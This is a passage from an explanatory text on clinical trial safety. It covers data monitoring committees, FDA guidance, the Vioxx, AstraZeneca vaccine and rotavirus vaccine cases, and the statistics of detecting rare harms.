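Stopping early is especially likely to miss harms that take time to develop. If a trial stops after a year, it can't reveal a cancer that the drug causes in the third year. Following the participants for longer only partly solves the problem, because the placebo group will usually be offered the drug, as the women in the AZT trial were. After that, researchers no longer have an untreated group for comparing later illnesses.

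When a trial stops early for benefit, doctors may be left with an exaggerated estimate of the drug's benefit and very little evidence about its harms. Designers can reduce both problems by not letting the trial stop for benefit until a minimum number of people have taken the drug for a minimum time. But if the drug saves lives, some people in the placebo arm may die while the researchers wait.

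## Who watches the results while a trial is running

A stopping boundary is useful only if someone compares the arms while the trial is running. Many harms, such as heart attacks in people with diabetes, are common without the drug, so comparing the arms is also the only way to notice an excess.

But anyone who sees the results by arm can bias the trial. An investigator who knows patients on the drug are doing better may hesitate to enrol new patients because they might get the placebo. A company that sees the results may change an endpoint or stop recruiting some group of patients. It may have good reasons, but nobody outside the company can tell how much the early results influenced the decision. The company also has money at stake, and its employees could trade shares on what they know.

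The usual solution is a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who see the results for each arm of the trial while nearly everyone else remains blinded. A few trials had such committees in the early 1960s. In 1967 advisers to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, recommended making them a formal part of large trials. Drug companies began to use them widely in the 1990s.

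### How a committee works

Most of what follows on data monitoring committees comes from the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the agency's guidance for sponsors. The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually appoints a monitoring committee's members. There may be as few as three members, mostly doctors who specialise in the disease, with at least one statistician. Trials with unusually high risks may also have an ethicist on the committee. Members should not be investigators in the trial and, apart from their fees, should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment.

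A charter sets out when the committee will meet, which data it will see, who may attend and how it will handle conflicts of interest. Like a protocol, it fixes the procedures before anyone knows the results.

In the open session of a meeting, the sponsor and investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and data quality, with all arms combined. They then leave, and the committee examines the results by arm in a closed session. The only other person present is normally the statistician who prepared the results.

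That statistician does not vote and ideally has no part in running the trial. The trial's main statistician would know the data better but, after seeing the interim results, would attend planning meetings knowing which proposed change would make the drug look good. Even a facial expression could give something away, and so could a request for data. If a committee routinely receives only safety data and then asks for data on benefits, the sponsor can guess that the committee has found a harm, as the statistical firm Cytel points out in *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments*.

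Some committees prefer to see the arms labelled only A and B, as the board monitoring CAST did at first, but the FDA recommends that members have access to the real assignments. A committee needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and its members can't apply that rule if they don't know which arm is which.

After most meetings, the committee recommends continuing the trial unchanged, and its report to the sponsor may be a single sentence. It can also recommend ending the trial, pausing enrolment until it has resolved a doubt, lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk, or telling participants about a new danger.

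The sponsor decides whether to follow these recommendations, and the FDA will "rarely, if ever" tell it which decision to make. But a sponsor that ignores a warning must still investigate whether the law requires it to report the harm to the FDA. The agency also asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, even one about harms that are not serious. An ethics committee that learns of the recommendation can also act on it.

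### Why a boundary is a guide and not a command

Suppose the 200-death trial from the last section has its third look after 120 deaths, 45 on the drug and 75 on placebo. That difference of 30 crosses the O'Brien-Fleming boundary for benefit. But suppose 12 people on the drug have also had liver failure, compared with one on placebo, and most of those cases appeared in the past two months. The boundary is based only on deaths, so the committee may reasonably want a few more months of data before it recommends stopping the trial early, which could lead to the drug going on sale.

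Committees also have to consider whether the data are complete, whether the benefit is likely to last and what other trials have found. The FDA therefore expects a sponsor to let the committee use its own judgement when the results cross a boundary.

A committee can continue a trial after the results cross a boundary for benefit without increasing the risk of a false positive. But if it stops the trial for benefit before the results reach the boundary, the type I error rate is no longer known, and the result may be hard to interpret.

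### The FDA's 2024 draft

In February 2024 the FDA proposed replacing its guidance with a new version, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Under both documents, US regulations require a committee in only one situation, emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. They differ mainly in what they recommend:

| | 2006 guidance | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| When to have a committee | Mainly trials that compare deaths or other major harms, or carry unusual risks; not most trials, and seldom early ones | Strongly recommended if participants risk death or serious illness; no advice against using one in early trials |
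| Who prepares the results by arm | Preferably an outside statistician, but the trial's main statistician or a company employee may do it with safeguards | A statistician independent of the sponsor, with no role in changing the trial |
| Adaptive trials | No specific advice | The committee may handle simple planned changes; a separate committee may suit complex ones |
| Direct contact with the FDA | Rare cases of urgent concern | When the FDA has relevant and important safety information |

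The 2006 guidance and the draft mostly agree on confidentiality. Only the committee and its statistician should see results by arm, even if the arms have coded labels. The 2006 guidance also suggests ways to limit the damage if a company insists on interim results for business planning, such as sending the committee written yes-or-no questions, but the draft doesn't list any.

The largest addition to the FDA's guidance is the section on adaptive trials. In these trials, a committee might decide whether the results call for dropping a dose under a rule in the protocol. The FDA does not want the committee to invent a new rule after seeing the results, because a committee that knows which patients are doing best could redesign the trial around them. Members should therefore discuss hypothetical results with the sponsor before the trial begins.

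The draft also allows a separate safety group to compare serious adverse events by trial arm and advise whether to report them to the FDA. That group should not see data on benefit. One passage seems to apply the same restriction to data monitoring committees, although the FDA says elsewhere that they must weigh harms against benefits. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that a trade association for device makers and the drug company Regeneron objected. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation complained that the FDA had dropped its earlier suggestion to include patients or their relatives.

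The draft still does not appear to be final. *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), published on 31 July by Advarra, a company that runs such committees, describes the draft as neither final nor in effect. In September the FDA's website still listed the 2006 guidance as final.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The VIGOR trial compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Bombardier and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 that rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach and bowel problems. They also reported 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the naproxen group. Three more heart attacks in the rofecoxib group brought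 its full count to 20, for a relative risk of about 5, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 15.

The monitoring committee had seen signs of trouble a year earlier. Krumholz and colleagues (2007), in *What Have We Learnt from Vioxx?*, use documents that came out in lawsuits against Merck to describe its deliberations. By 1 November 1999, 79 people on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The members found the trend disconcerting but thought the numbers were small. In December they voted to continue the trial and asked Merck to write a plan for analysing cardiovascular events before the trial ended.

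The rough formula from the last section gives a z-score of 38/√120, or 3.5, for the difference. Chance alone would produce a score at least that far from zero in about one trial in 2,000. The committee had good reason to allow for the many outcomes it was monitoring, but the difference would still have been significant after correcting for 20 outcomes.

The committee's best defence is that VIGOR had no placebo arm, so the difference could have arisen because naproxen protected the heart, as Merck argued. But to account for all of the difference in heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of them, far more than aspirin does. Whichever explanation was right, people on rofecoxib were faring worse than people on naproxen. The committee could have asked Merck to tell participants this, as the hormone trial's committee had its participants told in 2000.

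Merck's plan set the cutoff for counting cardiovascular events a month before the cutoff for stomach and bowel events, so the published paper left out three heart attacks. The journal's editors later criticised the authors for not disclosing the different dates.

According to Krumholz and colleagues, the committee's chair and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock, and Merck gave him a consulting contract at about the time the trial ended. Nothing shows that either influenced his judgement. But the committee made a close decision in the company's favour, and these financial interests make that decision much harder to trust. Krumholz and colleagues were not neutral either, because they had advised people who were suing Merck.

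The APPROVe trial settled whether rofecoxib was dangerous. It tested whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel, and it had a placebo arm. Bresalier and colleagues gave the results in the same journal in 2005:

| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| People with a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event | 46 | 26 |
| Rate per 100 people per year | 1.50 | 0.78 |

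The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. In September 2004 the trial's safety board recommended stopping, about two months before the planned end. Merck accepted the advice and withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September. The board did its job, but the drug had already been on sale for more than five years.

Each committee monitored only its own trial. *Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) pooled the rofecoxib trials in the order they appeared and found that by the end of 2000 the relative risk of a heart attack was already 2.3 (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). Many of those heart attacks came from VIGOR, so the pooled result was only partly new evidence. Still, a committee covering the whole programme, an arrangement the FDA discusses in its 2024 draft, would have been better placed to test the naproxen explanation.

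Other trials of rofecoxib had less oversight. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) examined two of them, in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. By April 2001, Merck's own intention-to-treat analysis showed significantly more deaths on rofecoxib. When the FDA asked about the deaths that December, one of the trials was still running and had no data monitoring committee. Merck has maintained that it acted responsibly, and Psaty and Kronmal had advised its opponents in court.

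### The AstraZeneca vaccine

The committee for AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trial in the United States, Chile and Peru was much more independent. NIH appointed its 11 members, who also monitored other federally supported vaccines.

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, a relative risk of 0.21 (*AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19*, 2021). That night the committee wrote to the company and to government officials, accusing AstraZeneca of using "outdated and potentially misleading" data and of choosing the most favourable figure over the most complete one. Within hours the government institute involved in the trial made the committee's concern public, and the letter leaked to the press.

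According to The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a report based on the letter, the 79% efficacy figure came from cases up to 17 February. The committee had considered that figure unstable because experts had yet to decide whether many other possible cases were Covid-19. With data up to 16 March, efficacy was 75%, and it could fall to 69% depending on 33 unresolved cases. The committee had strongly recommended that the company resolve them.

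AstraZeneca's staff remembered it differently, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. In their account, the committee had approved an analysis of the 141 confirmed cases up to 17 February and had advised the company to check that later cases would not change the result much. The staff looked at the later cases and judged the effect negligible. They were astonished that nobody had called them before the criticism became public.

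Three days after its first announcement, the company published a corrected efficacy figure of 76%, based on 190 cases (Business Wire, 2021). The final paper, *Phase 3 Safety and Efficacy of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) Covid-19 Vaccine* (Falsey, Sobieszczyk and colleagues, 2021), reported 74.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 65.3 to 80.5%.

The disputed difference was small. *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine* records that the trial assigned two people to the vaccine for each one on placebo. With that ratio, an efficacy estimate of 79% from 141 cases has an interval of roughly 70 to 85%, which includes both 76% and 74%. The vaccine plainly worked, but the committee was right that 79% was too high. A company that knows of newer, less favourable results should mention them when it announces older ones.

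It is less clear that the committee's concern should have become public so quickly. Adrian Hill, one of the vaccine's developers at Oxford, called the committee's behaviour extraordinary. David DeMets, who had served on such committees for nearly half a century, said it was very uncommon for one to challenge a press release. A private call might have produced the same correction with less damage to confidence in the vaccine, but it might also have left the 79% figure uncorrected for weeks.

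### Objections to the system

Critics object that sponsors choose and pay the people who are supposed to check on them. The FDA concedes in its 2006 guidance that monitoring committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent". A member who recommends stopping a trial of a company's most valuable drug may doubt that the company will invite him again. The same objection applies to AI developers that select their own outside reviewers.

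One objection to strict rules is that the people who know most about a disease have usually worked with the companies that make drugs for it. The drug industry's US trade association argued in its comments on the 2024 draft that there are too few qualified people for very strict rules. A shortage may justify accepting a member who once advised the sponsor on another drug, but it is a poor reason to accept a chair who owns the sponsor's shares. A public body could also appoint the members, as NIH did for the vaccine trials, and the sponsor could still pay for their time.

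Secrecy is harder to avoid, because publishing a worrying trend could ruin the trial. Patients might leave, doctors might stop enrolling them, and the trial might never collect enough data to show that an early difference was due to chance. But secrecy also means that participants can't know the committee has seen such a trend and decided to wait, and outsiders can't check whether it decided well. The reasons for secrecy are much weaker once the trial is over. The FDA can then ask for the minutes and the interim data, but the public usually sees neither. Routinely publishing them after the trial would cost sponsors little and would let outsiders judge the committees' work.

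There is little evidence about how well data monitoring committees perform. ClinicalTrials.gov has an optional field for whether a trial has a committee. Comparing trials with and without committees would not help much, because sponsors appoint committees for the more dangerous trials. The best-known cases became public through lawsuits and leaks, which seldom reveal a committee that made the right decision.

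A committee can do some things that a fixed rule can't. In the rotavirus vaccine trial, the committee reviewed each case of a rare bowel disorder as it occurred. In CAST, the board checked for mislabelled pills before it acted on the deaths. Without a committee, either the sponsor would have to see the results by arm or nobody would, and both seem worse. But having a committee is not enough. The members of the VIGOR committee had the relevant numbers nearly five years before Merck withdrew the drug.

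## How many people it takes to find a rare harm

The VIGOR committee had 120 deaths and serious heart problems to compare between the arms. With a rarer harm, a committee may see one case in the whole trial, or none. What it can learn then depends mainly on how many people took the drug and how common the same illness is among people who didn't.

### When nobody has been harmed

Suppose n people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the drug harms a share p of the people who take it, one person escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean record becomes. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which its probability has fallen to 5%:

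(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n people has the event, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the **rule of three**. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, for groups of more than 30. The table shows why smaller groups need the exact formula.

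| People, none harmed | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The rule puts the whole 5% on one side. To match the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval, the limit would be 3.7/n. For 99.9% confidence it would be 6.9/n. (Testers can put the same kind of limit on how often an AI model gives a dangerous answer.)

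This limit is correct only if the researchers would have noticed every case. If they would have missed half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit also covers only harms that appear during the trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many people and for how long.

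There is also a Bayesian objection to the rule. In a well-known example, a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on X-rays, caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the rate of such reactions. A doctor who compared that limit with a well-measured rate of 0.2% for an older agent would choose the older one, even though the new one had caused no serious reactions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using cautious limits to make decisions can backfire in this way, and recommends a prior that includes what is already known. If experience with similar agents were counted as one reaction in 500 patients, for instance, adding the 167 new patients would give an expected rate of 0.15% and an upper limit of 0.45%.

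Priors meant to express ignorance can give different results, so they don't avoid the problem. For the contrast agent, two common ones give expected rates of 0.6% and 0.3%. An informative prior becomes less reliable the less the new product resembles the old ones, so the rule of three is more useful to someone who fears that the new product may be different.

### Seeing at least one case

The same equation shows how large a trial must be to have a good chance of seeing a harm at all. Onakpoya explains in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* that if a drug harms one person in 1,000, then 3,000 people must take it for a 95% chance of at least one case. With 1,000 people, the chance is only 63%.

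One case may not persuade anybody. A trial needs about 4,700 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least two cases, and about 6,300 to have the same chance of seeing at least three. But Onakpoya notes that trial reports sometimes leave out adverse events that affected fewer than 2% or 5% of participants, which prevents other researchers from adding up rare cases across trials.

A case of an illness is evidence of harm by itself only if the illness hardly ever occurs without the drug. Suppose three people among 3,000 develop a condition that normally strikes one person in 100,000 over the same period. The expected number of cases is 0.03, and the chance of three or more is about one in 220,000, so there would be reason to suspect the drug even without a control group. But if the condition normally strikes one person in 1,000, three cases would be expected even if the drug were harmless.

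*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of methoxyflurane, a painkiller that emergency patients inhale. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients, so finding no liver problems would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver problems for other reasons, so they added a control group of similar size.

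### Showing that a rate exceeds its background

When an illness also occurs without the drug, researchers have to show that it is more common with it, and this takes far more people. Let p₁ be the background rate and p₂ the rate among people on the drug. For a type I error of 5% (two-sided) and a power of 80%, the number needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

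Suppose the drug doubles a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The squared term is 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.002995 and the difference is 0.001, so

n = 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001 ≈ 23,500

A trial of that size would average 23.5 cases in the control arm and 47 in the drug arm, which gives a z-score of 23.5/√70.5, or 2.8. With an average z-score of 2.8, about four in five such trials would exceed the threshold of 1.96.

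If researchers already knew the background rate exactly, they would need only about 10,000 people, all on the drug. But that rate would have to come from people outside the trial, which would bring all the problems of an outside control group.

Common illnesses hide a drug's effect better than rare ones do. In each row of the next table, the drug injures one extra person in 1,000:

| Background rate | Rate on the drug | Relative risk | People needed in each arm |
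|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 23,500 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 11 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 163,000 |
| 100 in 1,000 | 101 in 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.4 million |

If the illness never occurred without the drug, 3,000 people on the drug would probably be enough to reveal it. A drug that causes a new disease is therefore much easier to detect than one that causes the same number of heart attacks.

### What regulators expect before approval

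Most drugs reach the market on much less evidence than this. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) is the US edition of an international guideline known as ICH E1. It covers drugs that people will take for more than six months for conditions that don't threaten their lives, and EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists it as current. It expects:

- about 1,500 people to take the drug in all, including those who take it only briefly
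- 300 to 600 of them to take it for six months
- 100 of them to take it for a year.

The last number comes from the rule of three. If none of 100 people has a serious reaction within a year, the true rate is probably no higher than 3%. The guideline relies on evidence that most adverse effects first appear within a few months, though it states that information on how they develop over time is incomplete.

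If none of 1,500 people suffers a particular harm, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1 in 500. If the drug seriously injures one person in 1,000, there is a 22% chance that none of the 1,500 will be injured, and at one in 10,000 the chance is 86%. It is even harder to detect an increase in an illness that people also get without the drug. Even if another 1,500 people took a placebo, the trials would have 80% power to detect a doubling only for illnesses that affect at least 1.5% of people without the drug. The guideline states that trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

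It also lists reasons to study more people, including a serious harm already known from similar drugs, worrying results in animals, a small benefit, and treatment of healthy people, only a few of whom would have fallen ill without it.

Because these trials are small, they can lead to misleading warnings later. Suppose doctors report a new reaction after approval, and none of the 1,500 trial participants had it. Nobody knows what share of cases doctors report, so regulatory guidance tells companies to estimate the reaction's frequency from the trials rather than from the reports, using the rule of three. This gives a frequency of up to 1 in 500, even if the truth is closer to 1 in 100,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes such results as paradoxical, since a harm that no participant suffered can appear more frequent than it is.

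### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the 1990s it killed about 600,000 children a year worldwide. In the United States it killed about 20 a year and put 50,000 in hospital. On 31 August 1998 the FDA licensed the first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield, for routine use in healthy babies.

The trials had turned up a few cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives the figures in CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999):

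| | RotaShield | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | 10,054 | 4,633 |
| Cases of intussusception | 5 | 1 |
| Cases per 10,000 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

The relative risk is 2.3, but the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 0.3 to 20. About 68% of the infants had received the vaccine, so if it was harmless, there was a 39% chance that at least five of the six intussusception cases would be among vaccinated infants. The timing was more suspicious, because three of the five vaccinated infants fell ill six or seven days after a dose. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the label as a possible reaction, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring.

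By 7 July 1999 doctors and others had reported 15 cases in vaccinated infants, 12 of which began within a week of a dose. That was not clearly more than chance would produce. Infants had received some 1.5 million doses by then, and at the background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year, about 15 cases would be expected in the week after a dose. But reporting was voluntary and missed an unknown share of cases. Records from a Californian health plan and from Minnesota, which did not depend on such reports, both showed about 300 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination. The Californian estimate rested on a single case in that week, and neither source was conclusive. CDC nevertheless advised doctors to postpone vaccination while it collected more data, and in October Wyeth withdrew RotaShield.

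Later studies put the excess at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The trials included about 10,000 vaccinated infants, so one extra case would be expected. The trials had produced a hint of the harm, and CDC made a good decision when it acted on weak but consistent evidence. The harm was serious for the affected infants. Of the first 15 reported cases, eight needed surgery, although all 15 infants recovered.

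### A trial built around one harm

Merck was already testing a different rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show that it did not have the same fault. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how the company designed the Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST). Three of its four authors worked for Merck when it was published.

The designers expected about 1.4 cases per 10,000 unvaccinated infants during the weeks of monitoring. By the formula above, detecting one extra case per 10,000 over that whole period would take roughly 300,000 infants in each arm. Merck planned to enroll 60,000 in total, with the option of adding groups of 10,000 up to 100,000. Even 100,000 was too few for an ordinary comparison, so the designers used what they had learned from RotaShield about when the harm occurs.

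Infants received three doses of vaccine or placebo, the first when they were 6 to 12 weeks old, an age when intussusception is relatively uncommon. Staff at more than 500 sites in 11 countries contacted the parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose. A blinded committee checked each suspected case against a fixed definition. If the committee confirmed the diagnosis, the safety monitoring board learned which arm the infant was in and decided at once whether the trial should continue.

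The board had two stopping boundaries. One compared the number of cases in the two arms within 42 days of any dose, and corresponded to a 95% interval for the relative risk that lay wholly above 1. If the vaccine was harmless, each case was equally likely to be in either arm, so by the binomial distribution the boundary would be reached with six cases in the vaccine arm and none in the other, eight and one, or ten and two.

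The other boundary counted only vaccinated infants who fell ill within seven days of a dose, the period in which most of RotaShield's victims had fallen ill. It compared them with placebo infants who fell ill within 42 days of a dose, which gave the board more cases. Over three doses, the shorter window covered 21 days for each vaccinated infant. The designers assumed 102 days for each placebo infant, because doses might be only 30 days apart and the 42-day periods could overlap. If the vaccine were harmless, 21/123, or 17%, of the counted cases would therefore be in vaccinated infants. Three early vaccine cases would cross this boundary if there were no more than one placebo case.

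Merck deliberately left both boundaries uncorrected for repeated looks because it preferred extra false alarms to a slow response. This added few false alarms, since there were so few cases to look at. In simulations of 10,000 trials, trials of a harmless vaccine crossed a boundary 6% of the time. Trials of a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk crossed one 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which of two CDC studies the risk estimate came from.

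To succeed, the trial had to avoid the boundaries and also end with an upper limit of no more than 10 on the 95% interval for the relative risk within 42 days. Merck expected only eight cases among 60,000 infants, and with so few, even a split of five to three against the vaccine would have exceeded that limit. If the limit had been 2, a trial of a harmless vaccine would have needed about 65 cases, and so some 470,000 infants, for an 80% chance of success. Regulators can set a stricter limit for more common harms. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* (Singh and Loke, 2012) mentions a limit of 1.8 for heart attacks and similar events with new diabetes drugs, which takes roughly 90 events.

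An FDA advisory committee unanimously approved Merck's criteria in May 2000, and the trial began the following January. After 60,000 infants the upper limit was still too high, so Merck enrolled another 10,000. Heyse and colleagues estimated that a conventional fixed-size trial would have needed about 85,000. Staff lost track of fewer than one infant in 1,000. This mattered a great deal because the result would depend on about a dozen cases, and a family may stop answering the phone because their baby is in another hospital for emergency surgery.

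*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reported the results:

| | RotaTeq | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Infants monitored | 34,035 | 34,003 |
| Intussusception within 42 days of any dose | 6 | 5 |
| Intussusception within a year of the first dose | 12 | 15 |

The published relative risk within 42 days, which adjusts for the trial's sequential design, was 1.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.4. The raw ratio was 1.2. The vaccine reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits for the types of rotavirus it targets by 94.5%.

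The interval is too wide to support the investigators' conclusion that the risk was similar in the two arms. Its upper limit, a relative risk of 6.4, would mean about eight extra cases per 10,000 infants, far more than RotaShield caused. The trial's completion without crossing either boundary is better evidence that RotaTeq was safer than RotaShield. A trial of a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk would have had only a 9 to 15% chance of reaching its end that way.

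### What REST could not see

RotaTeq does cause intussusception, though much less often than RotaShield did. The FDA commissioned a large US study after research in Australia and Mexico pointed to a risk from the newer rotavirus vaccines. In *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, Yih, Lieu and colleagues (2013) searched the records of three health insurers, which covered 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq. They compared the rate of intussusception soon after a dose with the rate three to six weeks after it, adjusting for age. In the three weeks after the first dose, there were about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants (95% interval 0.2 to 3.2).

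At that rate, we would expect half an extra case among REST's 34,035 vaccinated infants. The relative risk of 9.1 in the first week is consistent with REST's 1.6 over 42 days. If all the extra risk falls in one week out of six, the average over the 42 days is 1 + 8.1/6, or about 2.3, which is well within REST's interval.

The US estimate of 9.1 is based on only five infants who fell ill in the first week and three in the comparison period, and its interval runs from 2.2 to 39. When Yih and colleagues counted doubtful cases and missing records as real cases and also changed the age adjustment, the result was no longer statistically significant. The finding is convincing mainly because studies elsewhere agree with it. An NEJM summary gives a range of 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 for the two newer vaccines across several countries, mostly in the week after vaccination.

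Even monitoring after approval had missed the risk at first. An earlier US study of 309,844 first doses found a relative risk of 1.2 in the first week and no significant increase, although its researchers noted that they couldn't rule out an excess of up to 1.5 per 100,000. In 2008 Heyse and colleagues wrote that studies of the vaccine in general use were confirming the lack of any association, but those studies were too small to support that conclusion.

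A trial could not reasonably have detected RotaTeq's risk of intussusception before approval. At nine weeks of age the background rate is about 12 cases per 100,000 infants per year, or 0.7 per 100,000 in three weeks. Detecting a rise to 2.2 per 100,000 would take about a million infants in each arm. Children would have gone without the vaccine during such a trial, and the National Academies' *Priorities for the National Vaccine Plan* (2010) gives this as the reason not to delay a licence until trials have ruled out the rarest harms. RotaTeq would cause about 60 extra cases of intussusception among four million infants, roughly the number born in the United States each year, whereas rotavirus had been putting 50,000 American children in hospital every year.

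### Why it helped to know the harm in advance

REST worked because its designers knew which harm to look for. They could define a case precisely, tell parents which symptoms to watch for, time the phone calls to the days of greatest risk and base the stopping rules on a single illness. RotaShield's trials had none of these advantages. Heyse and colleagues estimate that a trial like REST would probably have stopped RotaShield, but nobody would have designed one before the first cases appeared.

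If the vaccine had caused some other illness just as often, the harm would have been much harder to detect, even among 70,000 infants. The board reviewed all the safety data every six months, but without a separate stopping boundary for each illness. If it had looked at 200 kinds of illness with six cases each, about three would have had all six cases in the vaccine group by chance, and that split was enough to stop REST.

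Evidence from outside a trial can help show which differences to take seriously. Singh and Loke describe a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone in which 14 people on the drug had bladder tumours, against 6 on placebo. The investigators discounted the 11 tumours found in the first year, 8 of them in the drug arm, because they thought a drug could not cause cancer so quickly. Counting every case except one benign tumour in the placebo arm gives a relative risk of 2.8, with an interval from 1.02 to 7.85. In a trial that recorded many illnesses, an interval that starts so close to 1 would normally mean little, but pioglitazone had already caused bladder cancer in animals. Singh and Loke overstate the result when they call the trial "conclusive proof", but the animal results were a good reason not to discount the early tumours.

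### Hidden high-risk groups

All these calculations use an average risk, which can conceal a much larger risk to a few people. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, so the average rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If 1% of them carry an unrecognised trait, the trial included only 30 carriers, and the result shows only that the rate among carriers is probably below about 1 in 10. If the drug injured 1 in 50 carriers and nobody else, there would be a 55% chance that nobody in the trial was injured.

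If researchers knew about the trait, they could recruit about 150 carriers instead of 15,000 ordinary participants and have the same 95% chance of seeing a case. But it would be hard to justify recruiting people because they are more likely to be injured. Singh and Loke point out that trials tend to exclude patients at high risk, which lowers the number of adverse events and leaves no direct evidence about the people most likely to have them. In trials of one inhaler for chronic lung disease, the extra deaths were concentrated among patients who already had heart disease or an abnormal heart rhythm. A later trial of the same class of drugs found no increase in heart attacks, but it had excluded patients with heart disease.

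Older infants could be a group of this kind for rotavirus vaccines. The background rate of intussusception rises from 12 cases per 100,000 infants per year at nine weeks of age to 62 at about six months. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by the same factor at every age, a first dose at six months would cause about five times as many extra cases as one at nine weeks. REST could not test this because it gave no first doses after 12 weeks. CDC said it was continuing to monitor RotaTeq after approval because infants in routine use might differ from those in the trial.

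## Judging single cases and early warning signs

When only one person in a trial suffers a severe harm, researchers learn little by comparing the arms. They therefore examine the case itself and look for milder damage of the same kind in other participants.

### From the clinic to the regulator

Suppose a woman in a placebo-controlled trial of an arthritis drug goes into hospital with jaundice in her sixth week. Her illness is a **serious** adverse event because it put her in hospital. Events that kill, threaten life, disable someone or cause a birth defect are also serious. The FDA also includes events that may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. "Severe" only describes intensity, and a severe headache is usually not serious.

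Once the investigator has reported the case, the sponsor decides whether the event is **suspected**, meaning that there is some evidence that the drug caused it, and whether it is **unexpected**. An event is expected only if the investigator's brochure, the sponsor's summary of what it knows about the drug, lists it in the same form and at the same severity. If the brochure mentions only mild rises in liver enzymes, for example, jaundice is still unexpected. The CRC Toolkit, a website for trial coordinators, reproduces the legal definitions.

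If the event is serious, suspected and unexpected, the sponsor must notify the FDA and every investigator using the drug. The regulation in the eCFR gives the sponsor 15 calendar days after determining that the event qualifies. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must tell the FDA within 7 calendar days of first hearing of it, according to Advarra's *Q&A* on the reporting rules. The European Union also uses limits of 7 and 15 days.

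The investigator may break the blind in an emergency if the woman's treatment depends on knowing what she took. Otherwise, the sponsor's safety staff normally look up her assignment before reporting the case and don't share it with the people running the trial. If she was on placebo, the drug did not cause her jaundice and there is usually nothing to report. Sponsors don't look up the assignment for every serious event. In a trial whose endpoint is death, doing so for everyone who died would reveal the result, so the data monitoring committee compares deaths between the groups instead.

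### Did the drug cause it?
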